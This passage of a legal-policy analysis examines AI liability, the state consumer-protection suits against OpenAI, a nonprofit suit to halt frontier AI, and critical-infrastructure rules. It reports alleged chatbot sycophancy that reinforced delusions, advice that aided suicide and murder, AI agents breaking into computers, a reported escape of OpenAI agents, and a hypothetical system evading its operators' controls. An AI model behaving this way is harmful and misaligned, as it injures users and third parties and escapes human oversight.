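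Stan reports that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots with Section 230, the immunity for online platforms. *Garcia* does not settle whether that immunity covers chatbots, because Character Technologies did not base its motion to dismiss on Section 230. The defence would be more plausible if a chatbot merely quoted a web page, or if the claimant objected only to words the user had typed.

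### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

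The old problem with information partly remains. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice in a newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's recitals similarly exclude information, such as the content of media files or e-books. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous medication schedule is only information. The patient could answer that the software itself produced the schedule and did so badly. The patient seems to have the better argument, but courts have not yet decided the question.

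The directive also makes the claim easier to prove. A patient harmed by such a schedule would first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps the chat log and a doctor's report. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, while protecting trade secrets and limiting the order to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

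- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once the patient proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions. One of the presumptions will be of limited use at first for many AI systems, because a claimant cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties until those duties apply.

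A software company also remains responsible for defects that arise after sale while the product is under its control, including those caused by an update or by the lack of a security update. It can still escape liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence could matter for advanced models, which sometimes have capabilities that surprise their developers. However, the test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance of published research.

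The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It drops the old €500 threshold for property damage and the option for states to cap a producer's total liability at €70 million or more. It does not cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. A user could therefore claim for a diagnosed depression caused by a chatbot, but not for savings lost through its tax advice.

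Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for example, drafted a new statute to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and victims may be able to claim compensation from the state.

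### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It could have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as job applicants who suffer discrimination. An applicant would have had to prove that the provider had broken a relevant duty, for instance by using unrepresentative training data, and that the AI system's output had caused the loss. The court could then have presumed that the breach caused the output, so the applicant would not have had to trace how the data affected the model.

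The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. It said it foresaw no agreement between the legislators. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary. That is not true for discrimination, because neither law lets victims sue over it.

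### Liability beyond what a company can pay

Shavell's worry about firms that would go bankrupt before paying is most serious for catastrophes. Suppose that releasing an AI model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $10 million. A developer that had to bear the whole loss would have reason to spend up to $10 million to eliminate the risk. But a developer worth $500 billion cannot lose more than $500 billion, so its expected liability is only $500,000. For a start-up worth $1 billion, it is $1,000.

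In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. For example, a system might evade its operators' controls and disable equipment in one hospital before engineers stop it. The developer would pay for both the injuries and the much larger risk it had taken.

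The size of the award depends on how likely such a near miss is. If the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a near miss for which someone can sue, the award must be $10 million divided by 0.01, or $1 billion. Before release, the developer then faces an expected cost of $10 million, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. A precaution that halved the chances of both the near miss and the catastrophe would save the developer an expected $5 million, so it would be worth buying at any lower price.

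The result is very sensitive to the estimates:

| Chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected loss | Award if a near miss has a 1-in-100 chance | Award if a near miss has a 1-in-10 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

No court has reliable figures for either probability, and experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe span a far wider range than the one in the table. An award based on a rough estimate could still deter better than no award, but a jury might have to choose between $100 million and $100 billion based on the testimony of two expert witnesses.

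Developers might also respond in the wrong way. A measure that halved visible near misses but left the chance of catastrophe unchanged would save the developer the same $5 million. Weil therefore wants the largest awards in cases where preventing the small harm would also have helped prevent the large one. This makes sense in theory, but the court would have to know how the two kinds of failure are related.

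American law would need to change as well. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the hospital's patients received $5 million, a nine-to-one award would be $45 million, far below the $1 billion the calculation requires. Defenders of the proposal can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court considered the harm the defendant's conduct might have caused. But in 2007 the court ruled that juries may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case, and almost all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it. The EU directive provides only for compensation.

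### Insurance

A $1 billion award would bankrupt a $1 billion start-up, so what a firm can pay still limits its liability, even for smaller awards. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have its own money at risk, and could inspect a model, charge more for a dangerous one or refuse to cover it.

Insurers set premiums for cars and houses using long records of past losses, and no such records exist for advanced AI. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, but one faulty model could injure the customers of thousands of companies at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

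Nuclear power shows that compulsory insurance for a rare disaster is possible, within limits. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion, and federal law limits the operators' liability to that amount. A fund of the same size would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. Insurance for AI therefore looks more useful for paying near-miss awards than for covering a catastrophe. If no insurer would cover a model at an affordable price, compulsory insurance would keep it off the market.

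### Users and other companies

Defendants often argue that somebody else caused the harm. OpenAI responded to the Raine suit in November 2025 by saying Adam had broken its terms of use and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. American courts traditionally held that suicide was the victim's own act and ended the defendant's responsibility, but they have recognised exceptions. A jury may also divide responsibility between the user and the company.

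The argument is harder to dismiss when the user harms someone else. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. A deliberate crime can relieve a manufacturer of responsibility, but less readily if the crime was foreseeable and the product made it easier. The EU directive is more generous to victims because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the victim's own fault may.

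Responsibility is also disputed among the companies that build an AI product. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others had added. Sharkey suggests that, by analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to act once it learns that people are retraining the generator on images of child abuse. The analogy goes beyond the ruling, which concerned maritime law and products that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without such training. A better argument for Sharkey's conclusion is that the generator's maker may be best able to add a safeguard.

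### Autonomous agents

With an ordinary tool, the user is liable for misuse and the maker for failures in normal use. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI agents will undermine this division, because he expects agents that serve many people at once or act on instructions too vague to make anyone responsible for the result. On this view, a developer that cannot predict what its agent will do cannot reduce the risk, so strict liability may simply stop it from releasing the agent.

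A developer can reduce the danger without predicting each action, however, by limiting an agent's access to bank accounts, testing it for longer or releasing it to fewer people. Strict liability encourages all of these precautions, as well as delaying release, because the developer pays for the harm that remains after reasonable care. Courts have also so far been unwilling to treat an agent as the legal actor in place of its owner. In August 2026 a federal appeals court said that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under American hacking law, as Techdirt reported. That leaves open which person, and two companies may each blame the other, delaying compensation for the victim.

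Leicht also objects that liability ignores benefits, since a company gets no credit in a lawsuit for all the other people its system has helped. This overlooks the risk-utility test, under which a jury weighs a design's benefits against its risks. The objection is stronger against strict liability without such a test. A company can charge its customers for much of the benefit its product provides, but it can't charge for benefits that reach everyone, such as a scientific discovery, so this kind of liability may lead it to release too little.

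### Slow courts and harms without survivors

*Garcia* took about fifteen months to go from complaint to settlement, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time. Courts can move faster when a particular person is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days of the lawsuit, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account locked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

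Sharkey sees lawsuits as a way to make defendants disclose information that regulators can use while they are still writing rules. Even a slow case can do this if the evidence becomes public. A confidential settlement reveals much less, and defendants have the most reason to offer one when the evidence is damaging.

Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* discusses whether someone could sue beforehand, and the lawyers in it urge caution. American federal courts normally require a claimant to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a small risk shared by everyone is unlikely to qualify. Weil's near-miss awards avoid this obstacle because the claimant has already suffered a smaller injury. They help prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning only to the extent that developers take general precautions for fear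 of other awards.

Some of the worst accidents might also involve a model that its developer uses only internally. Leicht points out that product rules do not cover such models, and strict product liability likewise applies only if someone has supplied the product. Weil would close this gap by treating the development of dangerous AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Companies are already strictly liable under this category for damage from blasting with explosives, and AI developers would be liable in the same way whether or not anyone had sold the model.

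## Consumer protection law

A consumer protection authority can act as soon as a company misleads its customers or treats them unfairly, whereas a product liability claim must wait until a product has hurt someone. In 2026, consumer protection law became the main way for American states to sue AI companies. At least eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November, relying mainly on general statutes that predate chatbots by decades. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a commentary from the privacy group EPIC, welcomes this approach, arguing that no law has an exemption for AI. General statutes are also harder for federal efforts against state AI law to displace, because they do not mention AI.

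### Deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and most states have similar statutes. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and an enforcer needs to satisfy only one.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". To prove deception, Florida must first show what the statement conveys and that it is likely to mislead. A parent would probably take it to mean that the standard settings stop ChatGPT from giving teenagers dangerous advice, so Florida would try to prove that they often fail to. The court then asks whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. If the advertising targets a group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

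Last, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or use. Claims about children's safety usually meet this requirement easily. The enforcer does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Leaving something out can also be deceptive. Florida objects that OpenAI's advertisements presented ChatGPT as a help with farming, car repairs and healthcare without mentioning that it can be wrong. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT itself displays a warning about mistakes. This helps its case, but under the FTC's long-standing policy, a later warning does not always cure an advertisement that has already misled people.

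Vague claims are harder to challenge than specific promises. OpenAI describes safety as "core to our mission", and courts tend to treat such statements as puffery, meaning praise too general for anyone to rely on. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. A court could check that pledge against the company's records.

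### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company told the truth about it. Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, the practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida relies on a state court decision with nearly the same wording.

Several states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT so agreeable that it reinforced users' delusions. A hospital admission would clearly count as a substantial injury, and a small loss to each of a million people can count too. Whether users could have avoided the injury depends on what they knew. An adult can close the app, but someone losing touch with reality may not recognise the danger, and a 12-year-old probably won't either.

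OpenAI's best defence lies in the weighing of benefits against harm. Millions of people find ChatGPT useful, and Florida's separate design-defect claim, that the dangers outweigh any benefit of such a chatbot, looks very hard to prove. The states have a stronger case if they attack one feature, the chatbot's excessive agreement with users. A court would then compare the harm from that feature with whatever users gain from it, and OpenAI could remove it without withdrawing the chatbot.

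### Advantages for public enforcers

Adam Raine's parents have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death, but Florida can win its deception claim without proving that any particular person was injured or even believed the advertising. To prove unfairness, the state must show injury to consumers generally.

The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product matters much less under consumer protection law. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act covers any "good or service" and any other "thing of value". The clause in OpenAI's terms of use that sends users' disputes to private arbitration does not bind the state, because the state did not agree to those terms.

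Free speech is also a weaker defence under consumer protection law. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and Section 230, which concerns other people's content, does not cover a company's own statements about its product. Both points help a state that challenges what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. If the state instead challenges what ChatGPT said to a user, OpenAI can raise the arguments made in *Garcia*.

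An enforcer that wins can obtain an injunction and, under many state statutes, a penalty for each violation. In its case against OpenAI, Florida nevertheless added negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance to its four claims under the consumer statute. It disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

### What the FTC can recover

The FTC applies the same two tests but has weaker financial remedies than many states. For decades it asked federal courts to order companies to return money they had obtained by deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender that had been ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the FTC had used for these requests allows only injunctions.

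The FTC can still seek refunds in other ways. If a company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise it must usually win a case in its own administrative system, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Many companies agree to pay in a settlement instead.

The FTC normally cannot seek penalties for a first breach of the general ban on deception. It can seek them, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, if a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, such as the one on children's online privacy. It can also seek them if the company knew that the agency had already ruled the same conduct unlawful in a contested case. An AI company that makes a misleading safety claim for the first time may therefore face only an order to stop.

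The FTC's AI cases in 2025 were mostly about exaggerated claims. In January accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. In April the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in a test on general-purpose text. In August the agency sued Air AI, alleging that false claims about the company's software and the earnings it could bring had cost some small businesses up to $250,000.

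The agency has been more cautious about acting on what AI systems can do. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions, but it did so for a study and did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. In December it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency's new leadership concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

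In 2026 the FTC turned to the largest developers. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible consumer harm, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), summarising CBS and ABC reports, says the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.

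These incidents include AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. If the FTC treats the break-ins as unfair, it will have to explain why a developer is responsible for its agents' actions, given that the agency now thinks Rytr was not responsible for how people might use its tool. It could answer that the break-ins actually happened, whereas the case against Rytr rested largely on potential misuse.

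### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. It alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. Florida also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It brings this claim under its own statute rather than the federal children's privacy law, arguing that breaking the federal law is an unfair practice under the state one.

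Florida asks for damages, penalties and an order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. In September it also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It also said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

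On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violence.

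The eight suits differ slightly. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa adds one about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The states want penalties and, as Claims Journal reports, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls.

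Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state accuses them of breaching consumer protection laws with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. The state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act allows injunctions and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. California's attorney general sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims and calling OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

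The demand about self-improving models fits these suits poorly. An injunction normally stops the unlawful conduct, so the usual order against a false safety claim is to stop making it. A judge could order OpenAI to add age checks or undergo safety audits, because both relate to how it treats its users. The phrase "aligned with human values" is also too vague for a judge to enforce, unless the states can propose a test for models to pass.

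### A penalty calculation

Florida's statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation. Florida lists five kinds of deceptive statement or omission, and alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The table is based on an assumed 2 million users, including 20,000 under 13.

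| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of deceptive statement or omission | 5 | $50,000 |
| Each user under 13 whose data OpenAI collected | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |

The first figure would be too small to matter to a company that Florida values at over $850 billion. The last is so large that a court would almost certainly reduce it, since the statute sets only a maximum and the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. Counting children is the most defensible of the three methods for the privacy claim, because the company owed a duty to each child's parents.

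Other states count violations differently. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act allows $40,000 per violation, four times Florida's maximum, but repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create more violations. If an Iowa court found five separate deceptive practices, the maximum would be $200,000 no matter how many Iowans saw them. By contrast, a New Mexico jury in March 2026 ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a statute with a maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies at least 75,000 violations.

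### The Meta settlement as a model

The suits against OpenAI closely resemble earlier ones against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, most of them in a joint federal case. They alleged it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked, told the public the platforms were safe, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta settled in August 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, this consumer protection strategy won $942 million from Meta.

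The settlement shows that states can obtain a large sum without proving what social media did to any one child. But $942 million is less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, and the litigation took almost three years. A case against OpenAI that lasted as long could end with promises about models the company no longer offers. A settlement also doesn't resolve whether the states' legal theory was right, so OpenAI can contest it from the beginning.

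Parts of the OpenAI cases may be easier for the states than the litigation against Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own replies, whereas Meta could argue that other users had created the harmful posts. OpenAI may also still have the logs. But the eight states that sued in October have less bargaining power than the 42 states had against Meta, even with Florida, Texas and California pursuing their own cases.

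### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies on a California statute that prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice.

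The word "unlawful" gives the statute its reach, because it lets a plaintiff borrow a breach of almost any other law and treat it as unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves,
- building AI that equals human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence),
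- putting advanced AI into use when it could cause a catastrophe,
- putting AI into use that breaks into other people's computers, and
- putting AI into use that its developer could lose control of.

The hacking claim has the strongest legal basis because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal. However, computer crime laws generally require intent, and the companies will say they had none. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so for that claim the nonprofits argue more broadly that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property.

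Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in its November 2026 share-offering documents, that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

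Executives' statements about AI risk are generally admissible against their company, and they make it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. They are much weaker as proof that the danger is real, because an executive who puts the risk at 25% is still guessing. Relying on them in court could also discourage executives from speaking openly about risk, though securities law would still require a company that sells shares to disclose serious risks to investors.

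The nonprofits must first show standing. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property because of the practice, and fear of extinction does not qualify. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must serve the organisation's existing mission and be separate from the cost of suing. A general consumer group can probably show such a diversion more easily than a group that exists to campaign about AI, because dealing with such threats is already the AI group's ordinary work.

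If they have standing, the nonprofits must prove that future harm is likely enough to justify an injunction. They cite real incidents, including the July 2026 escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. These incidents suggest that further break-ins are quite likely, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of human extinction. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the nonprofits treat a poor understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Regulators approve medicines whose effects nobody fully understands, but they do so after trials, and the United States has no equivalent approval process for frontier AI models.

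The injunction's breadth may be the hardest problem. Hetzscholdt reports that it would prohibit the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on 12 November 2026, and prohibit AI systems from autonomously researching how to create more capable AI. A judge would have to decide whether a model that writes better code but gives worse medical advice is "more capable". California courts can decline to hear unfair competition claims that would make them act as a regulator or set complex economic policy, and this seems a strong candidate for them to decline. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on any internet-connected machine, would be much easier to justify and supervise.

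Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. None had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. Some of them also face the opposite complaint. In September an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A subscriber who gets a weaker model has a more conventional consumer injury than a person who fears a catastrophe, so the law's focus on customers may favour the antitrust suit.

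### People who are not customers

Consumer protection law works best when a company has made a promise to the people it harms. It also suits child users, who cannot easily protect themselves and whose parents rely on what the company tells them. It fits less well when the victims never used the product, which may be true of the two people killed at Florida State University and ChatGPT. Florida can seek penalties over the attack, but the money would go to the state, and the families have to bring their own suits. The state's attorney general now wants legislation that would make companies pay victims when chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal suggests that existing law does not do enough for victims.

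The same difficulty arises when an AI agent attacks another company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general published *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* under the heading of fraud protection and consumer alerts, although Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer at the time. A state could argue that OpenAI had misled its customers about how well it controlled its agents. The break-in would then be evidence of a different wrong, and any refunds would go to ChatGPT subscribers.

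Unfairness can sometimes cover harm to people who never used the product. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court considered a website that let people create cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to take money from account holders who had never visited the site, and the court held the website's operator responsible for the injury. By analogy, patients whose records an AI agent stole might count as injured consumers even if they had never used the agent. The analogy is less helpful for a model that its developer has only tested internally and that has not yet harmed anyone.

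A company can also avoid a deception claim by promising less. An AI developer that openly calls its model dangerous has not misled anyone about the danger. The enforcer would then have to prove unfairness, including an injury that the benefits do not outweigh.

### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, as well as conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort their decisions. It gives extra protection to groups that are vulnerable because of age or credulity. National authorities enforce it. For some cross-border infringements, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of groups of consumers.

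In 2025 Italy's competition authority used these rules to investigate the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised more visible warnings. Like the order against General Motors, the outcome left the product on sale and gave customers better information about it.

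## Critical infrastructure regulation

Critical infrastructure regulation is meant to keep essential services such as electricity running, whereas consumer protection law protects a power company's customers from misleading offers. A government identifies the operators whose failure would harm many people and requires them to secure their systems, plan for breakdowns, report serious incidents quickly and allow inspections. These rules don't compensate the people affected, so a family whose heating fails for a week in January has to seek money under its contract or liability law.

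### Designation and reporting under NIS2

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services. Under the previous directive, each member state chose most of its critical operators individually, and the choices varied widely. NIS2 instead lists 18 sectors and applies to most companies in them that have at least 50 employees, or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. States can still add a smaller operator, for example if it is the country's only provider of an essential service.

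These companies must assess their risks, check their suppliers' security, keep backups, and plan how to maintain service in a crisis. Their directors must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. Authorities can inspect large operators in the most sensitive sectors at any time, but usually need evidence of a problem before inspecting the others. The maximum fine for these large operators is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

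Suppose a power company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that it can no longer control its substations remotely. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday it must send an early warning, stating whether it suspects a crime and whether other countries might be affected. By 9 a.m. on Thursday it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. It must then submit a final report on the cause and remedy within a month of that notification.

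The company has to report even if nobody has lost power yet, because NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption. Reporting does not in itself increase the company's liability, which removes one reason to stay silent. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

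### DORA and the suppliers behind the banks

A bank that follows every security rule can still stop working if its cloud provider fails. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services took down several British banks' apps, along with many unrelated services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, addresses this dependence by putting the most important technology suppliers under direct European supervision.

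Three EU financial authorities designate these suppliers. They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms are, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Under DORA, the supervisor can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, the supervisor can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. It cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier, but a bank that runs most of its systems on one cloud can't leave it quickly. DORA therefore requires banks to prepare exit plans for services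 that support critical functions.

### AI inside essential services

Critical infrastructure regulation can apply to AI when it is a component of someone else's infrastructure. The European Commission lists safety components of critical infrastructure among the AI Act's high-risk uses, because their failure could endanger people's lives and health. The category covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that monitors pressure in a city's water pipes would qualify, but a program that only detects hackers would not, because the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

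Systems in this category must meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, but the Act exempts them from the rights impact assessment in Article 27 and the right to an explanation in Article 86. Providers also register these systems at national level, not in the public EU database.

The exemptions make sense for the pressure monitor, which makes no decisions about anyone. They are harder to defend for software that decides which neighbourhoods lose electricity first when the grid is close to collapse. If the software kept cutting off the poorest district because it had fewer businesses, residents there could not use the Act to find out why. A narrower reading of "safety component" would not help them, since the software would then probably not be high-risk. They could still rely on equality law or energy law, but they would have to discover the pattern themselves.

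If a high-risk AI system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its provider generally has two days to report the disruption under the AI Act. The infrastructure operator may also have to report it to a different authority within 24 hours under NIS2.

### AI as infrastructure

Several jurisdictions treat data centres and cloud services themselves as critical infrastructure. The EU covers both by category under NIS2. Australia added data storage and processing to its critical infrastructure law in 2021, and operators there have 12 hours to report the most serious cyber incidents. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. At that stage the government mainly promised them support in a crisis, and in November 2025 it introduced a bill that set out security and reporting duties. Singapore's parliament passed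 a law in 2024 that allows the state to designate major cloud and data centre operators.

None of these regimes lists the development of AI models as an essential service. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud provider under NIS2, whose recitals include software services in that category. But its duties would concern the security and availability of the service. If the model stayed online but gave every hospital the same wrong dosage, the reporting rules would apply only if the failure also compromised the service's data or systems.

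The case for designating a model provider grows stronger as hospitals and power companies come to depend on the same few models. DORA's criteria would suit this decision because they measure how much others depend on a supplier, which the AI Act's computing threshold does not. But a very capable unreleased model would score zero on dependence, even though it could still break into a power company's computers.

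### The United States after the 2024 framework

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure, written with a board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. The framework divided responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, the department recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that operators keep people involved in decisions that affected safety.

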